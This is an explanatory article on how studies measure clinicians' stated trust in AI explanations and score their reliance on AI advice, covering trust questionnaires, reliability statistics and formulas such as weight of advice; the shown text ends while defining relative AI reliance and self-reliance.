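# How clinicians' trust in AI explanations is measured, and whether it matches appropriate reliance

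## Trust, reliance and explanations in studies with clinicians

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medicine take data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a clinical note, and return a prediction, which may be a diagnosis, a risk, a measurement or a dose. In most uses a clinician still makes the decision and treats the prediction as advice. Many of these systems are neural networks, and a doctor cannot tell from the network why it labelled one scan as cancer and the next as healthy. Researchers have therefore developed methods that add an explanation, which is information shown with a prediction about why the model made it. This work is called explainable AI (XAI).

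Much of the case for explanations in medicine rests on the argument that doctors will not use a system they distrust, and that an explanation gives them grounds for trusting it. To test this, researchers compare how much clinicians trust a system with and without explanations. Papers often report that trust was higher with explanations. To interpret such a result, readers need to know whether the researchers recorded what the clinicians said about the system or what they did with its advice, and whether the advice was good.

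### One reader study from start to finish

The usual experiment is a reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found 67 on diagnosis that compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI. In 42 of those, clinicians interpreted cases both with and without the AI.

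In a British experiment, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate a fetus's age in weeks from an ultrasound image of its head (*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, 2025). Sonographers normally do this by taking measurements such as head circumference and comparing them with a growth chart. Here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

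In the first stage, each clinician worked through 65 images alone, giving an estimate for each, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and the features they based the estimate on. In the second stage, at least a day later, they repeated the task with the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks, shown beside each image but without an explanation. This was the prediction-only condition. The third stage, after at least another day, added an explanation to the same predictions. The model compared parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data, so the clinicians saw highlighted regions from both, under the motto "this looks like that". After the second and third stages, they filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I trust the algorithm", also rated from 1 to 5. Other studies collect a trust rating after every case.

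The measures in an experiment like this can change in different directions. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, though the second drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of their estimates that fell inside the model's range rose from 35% to 70% with predictions and 73% with explanations. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly when explanations were added, from 3.3 to 3.0, but chance could easily produce that change among ten people. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, which is distinct from trust in the model, rose slightly at every stage.

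The relevant comparison for explanations is between the second and third stages. If Nicolson and colleagues had compared only the first stage with the third, they could have reported that "explainable AI" cut the error by nine days, even though nearly all of that reduction came with the prediction alone.

### What clinicians see when they see an explanation

"Explanation" covers displays that have little in common beyond their purpose. The main kinds are these:

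- A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image to which the model's output was most sensitive.
- Feature weights list the inputs, such as age or blood pressure, with the amount by which each pushed the prediction up or down; a popular method, SHAP, takes its rule for dividing up the credit from game theory.
- Similar cases set the patient beside earlier ones that the model treats as alike, as in the ultrasound study.
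- A counterfactual describes a change to the case that would have changed the prediction, for instance a lower blood sugar that would have moved a patient out of the high-risk group.
- A confidence score gives the probability that the model attaches to its own answer.
- A text explanation gives reasons in sentences.

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They found that 58 used heatmaps, feature weights or similar explanations, which they call feature importance. Only 14 studies used examples, and eight used counterfactuals. SHAP was the most common single method, used in 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps, in seven.

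Researchers disagree about whether a confidence score counts as an explanation, since it shows how sure the model is but not why. Strong and colleagues discuss confidence scores together with heatmaps and similar cases as forms of explanation, while Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, treat them as a separate kind of information. A reader who sees the claim that "explanations increased trust" should therefore check which display the clinicians saw. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model focused on, but not how it used that part. They also cite work in which many saliency methods produced pictures that did not depend on the underlying model, so an explanation can persuade a doctor even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

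### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard definition of trust in this field predates modern medical AI and comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, set it out in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review in the journal *Human Factors*. They were concerned with people relying on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

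In their definition, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Uncertainty means that the user cannot simply check whether the advice is right, and vulnerability means that the user stands to lose something if it is wrong. Vulnerability is hard to reproduce in reader studies, where the images usually come from an archive and no patient's care depends on the answer. Two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings.

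Reliance is behaviour, which for clinicians means the observable influence of the AI's advice on their decisions. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and place it in a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and the user's confidence in their own skill often keep the attitude from leading to the behaviour, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

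A clinician's trust in an AI tool can differ greatly from their reliance on it, as two hypothetical doctors illustrate. The first works nights in an emergency department and would rate the hospital's sepsis alert 2 out of 5 on a trust questionnaire, because she has seen it go off for patients with nothing worse than a cold. But at four in the morning, with nine people waiting, she starts treatment whenever it goes off, because checking each chart would take longer. The second is a dermatologist who gives his lesion classifier full marks and recommends it to colleagues. He opens it only after he has made up his mind and keeps his own diagnosis when it disagrees, so it has no influence on his patients' care.

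Both cases are plausible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although they had said they preferred the automated kind. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, found the opposite pattern among students, who called AI unreliable, especially at mathematics, but relied on it anyway because it was available at two in the morning. Students are not clinicians, but clinicians on night shifts might rely on AI for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues point to clinical deployments where doctors rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, so the system made no difference to patients.

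In the ultrasound study, participants' comments about the explanations did not always match their reliance on the model or their accuracy. One participant stayed inside the model's range on every image in both AI stages, yet found the explanations not particularly useful and wrote that proof of accuracy was all the explanation needed. Another agreed with the model 97% of the time without explanations but only 69% with them, and reported having lost "interest in what the algorithm thought". A third found it interesting to see how the AI reached its answer, but made larger errors with the explanations than without.

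Inferring trust from behaviour is as error-prone as inferring behaviour from trust. In *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022), Browne, Bakker and colleagues apply Lee and See's definition of trust to hospitals and warn against inferring trust from any specific act. However, Nicolson and colleagues note that many papers use "trust" to mean weight of advice, a measure of reliance that records how far a person's estimate moves towards the AI's. Two papers can therefore both report that trust rose when doctors in one rated their trust higher and doctors in the other changed more answers.

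### When reliance is appropriate

More reliance is no better in itself than more trust. Whether a doctor should follow the advice depends on the advice, which gives four possible outcomes for each case:

| | The AI's advice is right | The AI's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The clinician does not follow it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

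Advice on a yes-or-no diagnosis can be classed as right or wrong, but every estimate of a quantity such as fetal age is off by some amount, so any cut-off would be arbitrary. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model's estimate with the clinician's own unaided estimate. They count following the model as appropriate if its estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's, and as over-reliance if it was further away. By this standard, a clinician whose estimate was twenty days out should move towards a model estimate that is ten days out, even though the model's estimate is poor.

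Doctors can appear to have good judgement just because they usually agree with an accurate system. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor who gets 80 right on her own accepts everything it suggests. Her score rises to 90, which benefits her patients, but she has also followed all ten errors and has not shown that she can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance for this reason, because such a user is merely complying with the system.

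The standard for stated trust is calibration, which means that trust is higher where the system is more reliable. If a tool reads adult chest X-rays well and children's badly, a radiologist with calibrated trust rates it high for adults and low for children. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also ask how finely trust matches differences in the system's abilities, since a person can have a sensible overall opinion of a machine without noticing which of its functions is weak. A single questionnaire at the end of a study cannot detect this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay people judging skin lesions, similarly criticizes existing research for often measuring trust as one global attitude, when calibration requires a comparison with the system's performance on concrete cases.

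Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance either. The doctor with the sepsis alert may have judged its quality perfectly.

### The assumed chain

Most studies of explanations and trust assume that an explanation raises trust, trust raises reliance, and reliance improves decisions. Nicolson and colleagues explicitly stated this as their hypothesis, but found little support for the first two steps. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, still refers to explainability as "a primary mechanism for supporting trust and promoting reliance".

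Explanations do not consistently raise clinicians' trust in AI. Among ten studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, explanations raised trust or related attitudes in four, lowered them in three and made no difference in three. The review's abstract summarizes these mixed results simply as an increase in clinicians' trust. In some of these studies, trust fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice, which is a desirable result. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, a case study from December 2025, cites another systematic review with similarly mixed results. In that review, explanations helped when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but had no effect or did harm when they were confusing or poorly suited to the task.

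Some indirect evidence links trust to reliance. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians who initially had a negative view of AI agreed with its recommendations less often, and one in which prior attitudes made no difference. These findings compare different clinicians, so they do not establish that a heatmap that raises a doctor's trust will also make that doctor follow the advice more.

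Whether relying on a model improves clinicians' decisions depends on whether the model or the clinician is better at the task. In the ultrasound study, the model's average error was 9.4 days and the clinicians' was 23.5, so moving towards the model's estimate was likely to reduce a clinician's error on most images. With a weaker model or stronger clinicians, doing the same would have made the estimates worse.

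Studies therefore need to measure each step separately: trust with a rating, reliance with a record of how decisions changed, and the quality of the result by comparing it with the truth. If a study finds higher trust and higher accuracy but doesn't record how decisions changed, readers can't know whether the trust affected the accuracy. Few studies measure all three. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance, although they define reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine, and count some related measures under other headings. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of their 45 studies, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes, 18 measured actions, and five measured all three.

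## How stated trust is turned into a score

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly, and most ask clinicians about it. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-report, meaning survey questions or rating scales. Nineteen used interviews or similar material, 17 looked at behaviour such as overriding the AI, and six compared trust or agreement with the correct answers. These counts overlap because some studies combined methods.

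The questions vary widely. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a review that found 30 scales for trust in technology. Even so, researchers most often wrote their own measure, and many of these were a single question. One reason is that researchers disagree about what trust is. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of thirty years of work, cites an analysis that collected more than 300 definitions. Some authors treat trust as a belief, others as a feeling, a willingness to take a risk, or reliance itself, and each definition leads to different questions.

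### The standard questionnaires

The most widely used scale comes from Jian and colleagues, who developed it more than twenty years ago for automated systems in general. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines into two clusters, trust and distrust, and drew 12 statements from them. Seven statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To calculate the score, the researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and averages all 12.

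Some of these statements are poorly suited to a clinical experiment. For example, "I am familiar with the system" counts towards trust, so a radiologist who first saw the tool twenty minutes ago has to give a low answer, which lowers her trust score regardless of what she thinks of the tool's advice.

Madsen and Gregor's scale for computer systems is longer. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) describes it as five groups of five statements, covering reliability, technical competence, understandability, confidence and personal attachment. The first three groups measure what Madsen and Gregor call cognition-based trust, which rests on a judgement of how well the system works and how clear it is. The other two measure affect-based trust, which rests on feelings and past experience. A pathologist who has used the same program for five years may be fond of it without knowing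 any more about its error rate. Medical researchers have mostly ignored affect-based trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies with clinicians and found that all ten measured cognition-based trust, but only two also considered feelings.

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, which grew out of research on automated driving, has 19 statements rated from 1 to 5. Only two concern trust in the system itself. The rest cover its reliability, its predictability, the user's familiarity with it, the intentions of its developers, and the user's general readiness to trust machines. This readiness is a personality trait, so averaging all 19 ratings mixes it with the user's opinion of one product. McGrath and colleagues measured the trait separately, among members of the public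 who read about a medical diagnosis app. The trait correlated at 0.53 with trust in the app when the app had performed well, and hardly at all when it had performed badly.

Hoffman and colleagues wrote their scale specifically for explainable AI. It has eight statements, which users commonly rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* adapts it to a sepsis tool called AI Med Predict. One item begins "I have confidence in the AI Med Predict system for risk prediction of sepsis" and has a second sentence stating that the tool works well. A nurse who believes the tool works well in general but would not count on it for her own patients cannot answer accurately with a single rating.

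### Working out a score

Suppose a researcher uses four of Jian and colleagues' statements, two of trust and two of distrust. A rating of 6 for "I am wary of the system" indicates low trust, so she cannot average it with a 6 for "The system is reliable". She reverses it first by subtracting it from 8, so that 7 becomes 1, 6 becomes 2, and so on. (On a scale from 1 to 5 she would subtract from 6.)

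Clinician A is an intensive care doctor who thinks the tool is good and checks it every time. Clinician B is a family doctor who has a low opinion of the tool but sees nothing in it to worry about.

| Statement | A's answer | A's score | B's answer | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident in the system | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| The system is reliable | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| I am wary of the system | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
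| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Mean** | | **4** | | **4** |

Doctors A and B answer every statement differently, but both get a trust score of 4. A third doctor who ticked the middle of the scale throughout would also score 4. If the researcher forgot to reverse the distrust items, A would score 6 and B would score 2. With the same pattern of answers on the full questionnaire, A would score 4.33 and B 3.67. These scores differ only because the full questionnaire has seven trust items and five distrust items.

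Mixing positive and negative items, and reverse-coding the negative ones, stops people who agree with every statement from getting a high trust score. But this treats distrust as simply the opposite of trust, and McGrath and colleagues found evidence against that. They ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. The trust and distrust items formed two separate groups, and wariness was associated with both.

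The assumption is especially doubtful for doctors. Clinician A's mix of confidence and wariness is roughly what a hospital would want from someone responsible for the final decision, yet only a doctor with no wariness at all can get the top score of 7. It is better to report the two halves separately, as Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) do in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, a questionnaire for members of the public.

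Scale length also matters when readers compare studies. A mean of 4 is high on a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, and below the middle of a scale from 1 to 10. To compare these scores, a reader can subtract 1 from the mean and divide by the number of points minus 1, which gives 0.75, 0.50 and 0.33. This puts the scores on the same range but does not correct for any differences in how people use longer and shorter scales.

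Even then, a mean has no natural benchmark. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians rated their trust in an interactive tool at an average of 5.18 out of 7, which the paper describes as moderately high. On the common 0-to-1 scale, that is 0.70. Because the clinicians rated the tool as a whole, the score does not show how much the explanations contributed to their trust. Their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate with the tool.

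### Single questions and ratings for each case

Many studies use one or two questions instead of a scale. Among the 29 trust studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues break down by method, 20 used closed questions, three used only open ones, and in six trust came up in the analysis of interviews. The reviewers also quote the questions, which show how much "trust" covers. "What is your trust level in this AI model?" is about the whole system, while "How much would you say that you trust the prediction of the model?" can be about one patient. An eye specialist who agrees with "I trust the predicted MD enough to incorporate it into my decision-making" (MD is a measure of lost vision) is saying that they intend to act on the output.

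Other items state a conclusion and ask clinicians whether they agree with it. One study used "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions", and another used "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A doctor who trusts the second system because of its published accuracy, and ignores its interpretations, could reasonably agree or disagree. Both items also require clinicians to judge what caused their own trust. An experiment with a prediction-only condition tests this without relying on clinicians' insight into their own thinking.

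To collect per-case trust ratings, researchers repeat the trust question for every patient or image. They have done this with dermatologists diagnosing melanoma. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a breast cancer study, participants answered "How much do you trust the AI system?" after each image, on a scale from 0 ("no trust") to 5 ("complete trust"). The paper calls this a 5-point scale, although it has six points. Because the question refers to the system rather than the suggestion on the screen, one participant may rate the system's general quality after every image while another rates each suggestion.

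The same study also recorded how far participants agreed with each suggestion, but it labelled the agreement scale with the same words, from "no trust" to "complete trust". A participant who fully agreed with the AI had to tick "complete trust", so any correlation between trust and agreement in the data comes partly from the labels.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each worked through 21 short patient descriptions. For each one, they answered three trust items, which the researchers combined into a score, and separately accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation.

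Asking about trust case by case lets researchers compare it with whether the AI was correct. If the AI gets eight of ten cases right, one doctor might rate her trust at 5 out of 7 every time, while another averages 5.5 for the eight correct answers and 3 for the two wrong ones. Only the second doctor's trust is calibrated, but both average 5 overall, and a questionnaire at the end of the study might well give them the same score.

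An easier compromise is to ask clinicians how much they trust AI for different kinds of patient. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute care clinicians, in which 75% said they somewhat or strongly trusted AI for stable ward patients, 47% for patients deteriorating on the ward, and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill. A single question about overall trust would have hidden these differences. The survey does not establish that the pattern is calibrated, because that depends on whether AI performs worse for sicker patients.

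### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and validity. It is reliable if people whose attitude has not changed get about the same score again, and if items meant to measure the same thing produce similar answers. It is valid if the scores measure what the researcher says they measure.

Researchers can test reliability by giving the questionnaire twice, but most report Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting:

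α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha is 0 when the answers to different items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. It approaches 1 when people who rate one item high also rate the others high, because the totals then spread out much more. Many researchers treat 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough. McGrath and colleagues obtained 0.94 for Jian and colleagues' 12 items.

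The alpha of 0.94 is high partly because the scale has 12 items. If the items vary about equally, that alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between items. Three items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only about 0.80. Alpha can't be calculated for a single question, so a researcher who uses one has to ask it again to check its consistency.

A high alpha does not establish that a scale measures only one thing, or that it measures trust. The 12 items that reached 0.94 fell into two groups in the factor analysis, and six statements about how pleasant the screen looks could also have a high alpha.

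Evidence of validity has to come from outside the scale. Larasati and colleagues distinguish construct validity, which includes whether scores are related to other things as theory predicts, from criterion validity, which is whether scores are related to a separate measure that matters in its own right. For clinicians' trust, the obvious criterion is whether they adopt the tool and how they use its advice. Larasati and colleagues report that Madsen and Gregor's scale had an alpha above 0.94 but poor criterion validity. They also note that Jian and colleagues did not establish their scale's validity, and that most studies that borrow a trust questionnaire run at most one validation test on it.

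McGrath and colleagues tried to fill this gap for Jian and colleagues' scale. They recruited 270 Americans online, who each read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual shopping assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed well or badly. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 in the good version and 2.66 in the bad one, so scores do vary with how well a system works. The scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the app. Personal characteristics and the app's performance accounted for 64% of the variation in intentions, and adding the trust score raised this to 88%.

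That is a strong result for a questionnaire, but the criterion was also a set of ratings. Participants filled in the trust scale and then, in the same survey, rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" for an app they had only read about. Someone who gives generous ratings to the first set will probably give them to the second. The association tends to be weaker when the criterion is behaviour. In an early draft of the work on the TAIGHA scale, trust scores correlated at 0.37 with reliance on the AI's advice, or about 14% of the variation.

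None of this recent validation work was on clinicians. McGrath and colleagues studied the general public. Larasati and colleagues built a 16-item scale around a tool that predicts cancer, but for people without expert knowledge, and Kopka and colleagues' scale is for people who ask AI about their own health. A patient given a diagnosis often can't check it, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan. The same statement about reliability may mean different things to them, so researchers who use these scales with clinicians still have to check that the scales work for that group.

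### What gets lost when researchers shorten or reword a scale

Answering a 12-item questionnaire after every image is tedious, so it makes sense to shorten it. McGrath and colleagues tested a three-item version that predicted people's intentions much as the full scale did. Many other researchers pick the items they like, or change them to fit the tool, and then cite the original as if its validation applied to their version.

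In the sepsis study, the researchers ran a factor analysis on Hoffman and colleagues' eight items, found that only the first four belonged together in their data, and dropped the other four. This is defensible, and they reported it. But their average no longer covers everything the original does. A reader cannot compare it with an eight-item average from another study, although both would appear in a literature review as "Hoffman's trust scale".

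A survey of nurses, *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, departs further from Madsen and Gregor's trust scale. It credits them with a six-item "AI Uncertainty Scale" containing the statement "There are many unknowns about AI". Uncertainty is not one of the five groups in their scale, and the statement is about AI in general, not a program the respondent has used. The survey's separate trust scale has eight items rated from 1 to 5, so scores can range from 8 to 40, but the paper gives the range as 5 to 40. One item is "I would rely on AI without hesitation", so a nurse who always double-checks a drug dose would get a lower trust score.

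Small changes in a question's wording can change trust scores substantially. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 clinicians rated their trust in AI-generated risk scores at 2.72 on average, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. When the question specified that the scores had passed large-scale external validation, meaning tests on data from outside the original development, the average rose to 4.39. The clinicians were responding sensibly to evidence of accuracy, but this 1.67-point rise was much larger than the 0.3-point drop produced by explanations in the ultrasound study. If a question about trust doesn't describe the evidence, each clinician has to guess at it, and those guesses affect the score.

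### What the reviews counted as trust

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched the literature in March 2023 for studies of whether explanations affected clinicians' trust. They found ten, listed here by size.

| Clinicians | What researchers recorded | Points on the scale | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295 physicians | Ratings, including intention to use the AI | 5 | Increase |
| 223 physicians reading X-rays | Ratings | 7 | None |
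| 86 radiographers | Ratings | 10 | Increase |
| 41 physicians and pharmacists | Ratings and interviews | 5 | Mixed |
| 31 pathology professionals | Ratings and interviews | 7 | Increase |
| 24 physicians and pharmacists | Interviews | – | Mixed |
| 13 radiologists | Confidence, as a marker of trust | 6 | None |
| 10 physicians | Ratings | 5 | Increase |
| 2 physicians | A formula combining impression and confidence | – | None found |
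| Number not given | Self-report, with no clear instrument | – | Increase |

The abstract lists five studies that found more trust, three that found no effect and two that found mixed effects, where trust depended on the kind of explanation. In the discussion, the reviewers say that two of the three found no effect and one reached no conclusion.

The five studies that favor explanations are weaker evidence than the five-to-three tally suggests. In the pathology study, 70% of participants agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but the question relied on people to judge their own attitudes. In the study of 295 physicians, those who found the AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it. This correlation between two opinions could arise because people who like AI rate everything about it highly. The study of antibiotic resistance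 did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. By contrast, the experiment with 223 physicians, who saw X-rays with and without annotations, found little or no effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate or worse in all ten studies.

The reviewers deliberately included outcomes such as confidence and intention to use to avoid missing relevant work, but their tally therefore combines different things. Strong and colleagues' self-report category is similarly broad. It includes confidence, willingness to use the system and perceived accuracy, and their count of 28 studies with increased trust includes increases in any such attitude. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues are stricter. They classified each question by its content, regardless of its original label, and kept trust in the system separate from the user's confidence in a decision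 and intention to use the system again.

The stricter practice is right because these measures can move in opposite directions. Confidence and trust did so in the ultrasound study, so a reviewer who used confidence to measure trust would have recorded the opposite result.

Some labels are even more misleading. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports on "behavioral trust", but its three physicians only compared the outputs of different models and stated which they would adopt, or which would persuade them to change their minds. These responses are intentions rather than behavior. The ranking also doesn't show whether the physicians trusted any of the models, since they could prefer one without trusting it.

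### Why ask at all?

Despite these problems, questionnaires are still useful because records of what clinicians do are also incomplete. If a doctor never opens the program, the hospital can't observe how she uses its advice, and her attitude may be the reason she doesn't open it. Strong and colleagues argue that trust shapes whether clinicians engage with a system at all, as well as when they follow or override it. Questionnaires are also the only practical way to find out what people think of a tool before anyone has installed it, and they can distinguish a doctor who follows an alert because she believes it from one who follows it because she has no time to check.

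A crude score may be good enough for detecting problems with adoption. If most of a department distrusts a tool, managers have a problem whether the average score is 2.1 or 2.4, and a few interviews would probably explain why. But it is a mistake to use the same score as evidence that clinicians will use the tool well. Nothing in a typical trust questionnaire depends on whether the AI was right about a particular patient, so a doctor who believes all of the AI's errors can still get the highest score.

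There is also no known discount that would correct the ratings for this. Strong and colleagues conclude that the studies measured trust in too many ways to show how far stated trust departs from observed reliance, or even in which direction.

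## How reliance is scored from decisions

To compare stated trust with behaviour, researchers score reliance from the decisions clinicians made during the study. The simplest scores measure how closely those decisions followed the AI's advice, whether or not the advice was right. Other scores also use the correct answer. The same decisions can look better on one score and worse on another, so readers need to know the formula to interpret a claim that reliance improved.

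### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. If a radiologist reads 100 scans and her final answer matches the AI's on 86, the agreement fraction is 0.86. Researchers can calculate it without knowing what she thought before she saw the advice, but leaving that out overstates the AI's influence. If she would have given the AI's answer on 70 of the scans anyway, the advice didn't cause most of the agreement.

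In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju define the switch fraction as the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, out of those where the two first disagreed. If a radiologist disagreed with the AI on 30 scans and switched on 16, her switch fraction is 0.53. To calculate it, researchers have to record a decision before the advice appears, and asking for that decision can change how people treat the advice.

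For quantities such as a dose or a fetus's age, most estimates change by degrees, so researchers use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 24 weeks, the model estimates 28, and she settles on 27. Her weight of advice is (24 − 27) / (24 − 28) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the model's estimate. A negative value means she moved away from it.

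The formula breaks down when the first estimate is already close to the AI's. If she starts at 27.9 weeks, sees 28 and settles on 27.5, she has changed her estimate by less than three days, but her weight of advice is 0.4 / −0.1 = −4. Averaging that image with nine at 0.75 lowers her mean to 0.28. If her first estimate equals the model's exactly, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out images on which the first estimate was less than a week from the model's. They reasoned that the two already agreed at that distance, because the model gave its estimates as two-week ranges. This is sensible, but the average then only describes images on which the clinician and the model initially disagreed.

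Overshooting is harder to fix. If the sonographer first estimates 24 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 28 and revises hers to 30, her weight of advice is 1.5, which would suggest more than complete reliance. She may have taken the advice as a hint that the fetus was older than she thought, then used her own judgement about how much older. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a higher value indicates greater reliance only if people rarely overshoot. Different habits can also produce the same mean. A sonographer who always moves halfway has a mean of 0.5, and so does one who ignores the model on half the images and copies it on the rest.

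None of these scores depends on the fetus's true age. Changing an estimate from 24 weeks to 27 makes it more accurate if the fetus is 28 weeks old and less accurate if it is 23 weeks old, but the score is the same either way.

### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

Where a decision is simply right or wrong, the clinician's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision can combine in eight ways. Raees and Papangelis found three "views" of which combinations count as appropriate reliance:

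| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
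| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

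The traditional view scores reliance using only the AI's advice and the clinician's final decision. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is clear, the AI also labels it clear, and she signs it off, but there is a tumour. This view counts her decision as over-reliance, although she would have missed the tumour without the AI.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view because of cases like this. They think it matters, especially ethically, whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon the right answer or the person could not have found it alone. They leave out the four combinations in which the first decision and the advice agree. If the final decision matches them too, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person instead abandons an answer that the AI confirmed, they doubt that "reliance"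 is the right word.

The appropriateness view excludes patients for whom the AI agrees with a doctor's mistaken first impression. This is a drawback in medicine because that agreement might stop the doctor from taking a second look or ordering another test.

Cabitza and colleagues introduced the dominance view in 2023 to record whether AI's influence on people's decisions helped or harmed them. It labels every combination of initial decision, AI advice and final decision, but the labels are confusing. When a doctor drops a wrong diagnosis for the AI's correct one, it calls this "beneficial over-reliance", whereas in most other papers over-reliance is always an error. A reviewer who pooled over-reliance rates without checking the definitions could count some correct decisions as errors.

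Eight combinations are also too few when there are more than two possible answers. A doctor may suspect pneumonia and the AI may suggest heart failure when the patient has a blood clot in the lung. Both are wrong, but the doctor can still switch to the AI's answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which used multiple-choice law school admission questions, counts switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, on the grounds that the advice could not have improved the result and the person would have learned more by working it out alone. In a hospital, the better choice would depend on which wrong diagnosis led to the safer treatment.

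### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four combinations they keep into two fractions:

RAIR = cases where the clinician switched to the right answer / cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the clinician kept the right answer / cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

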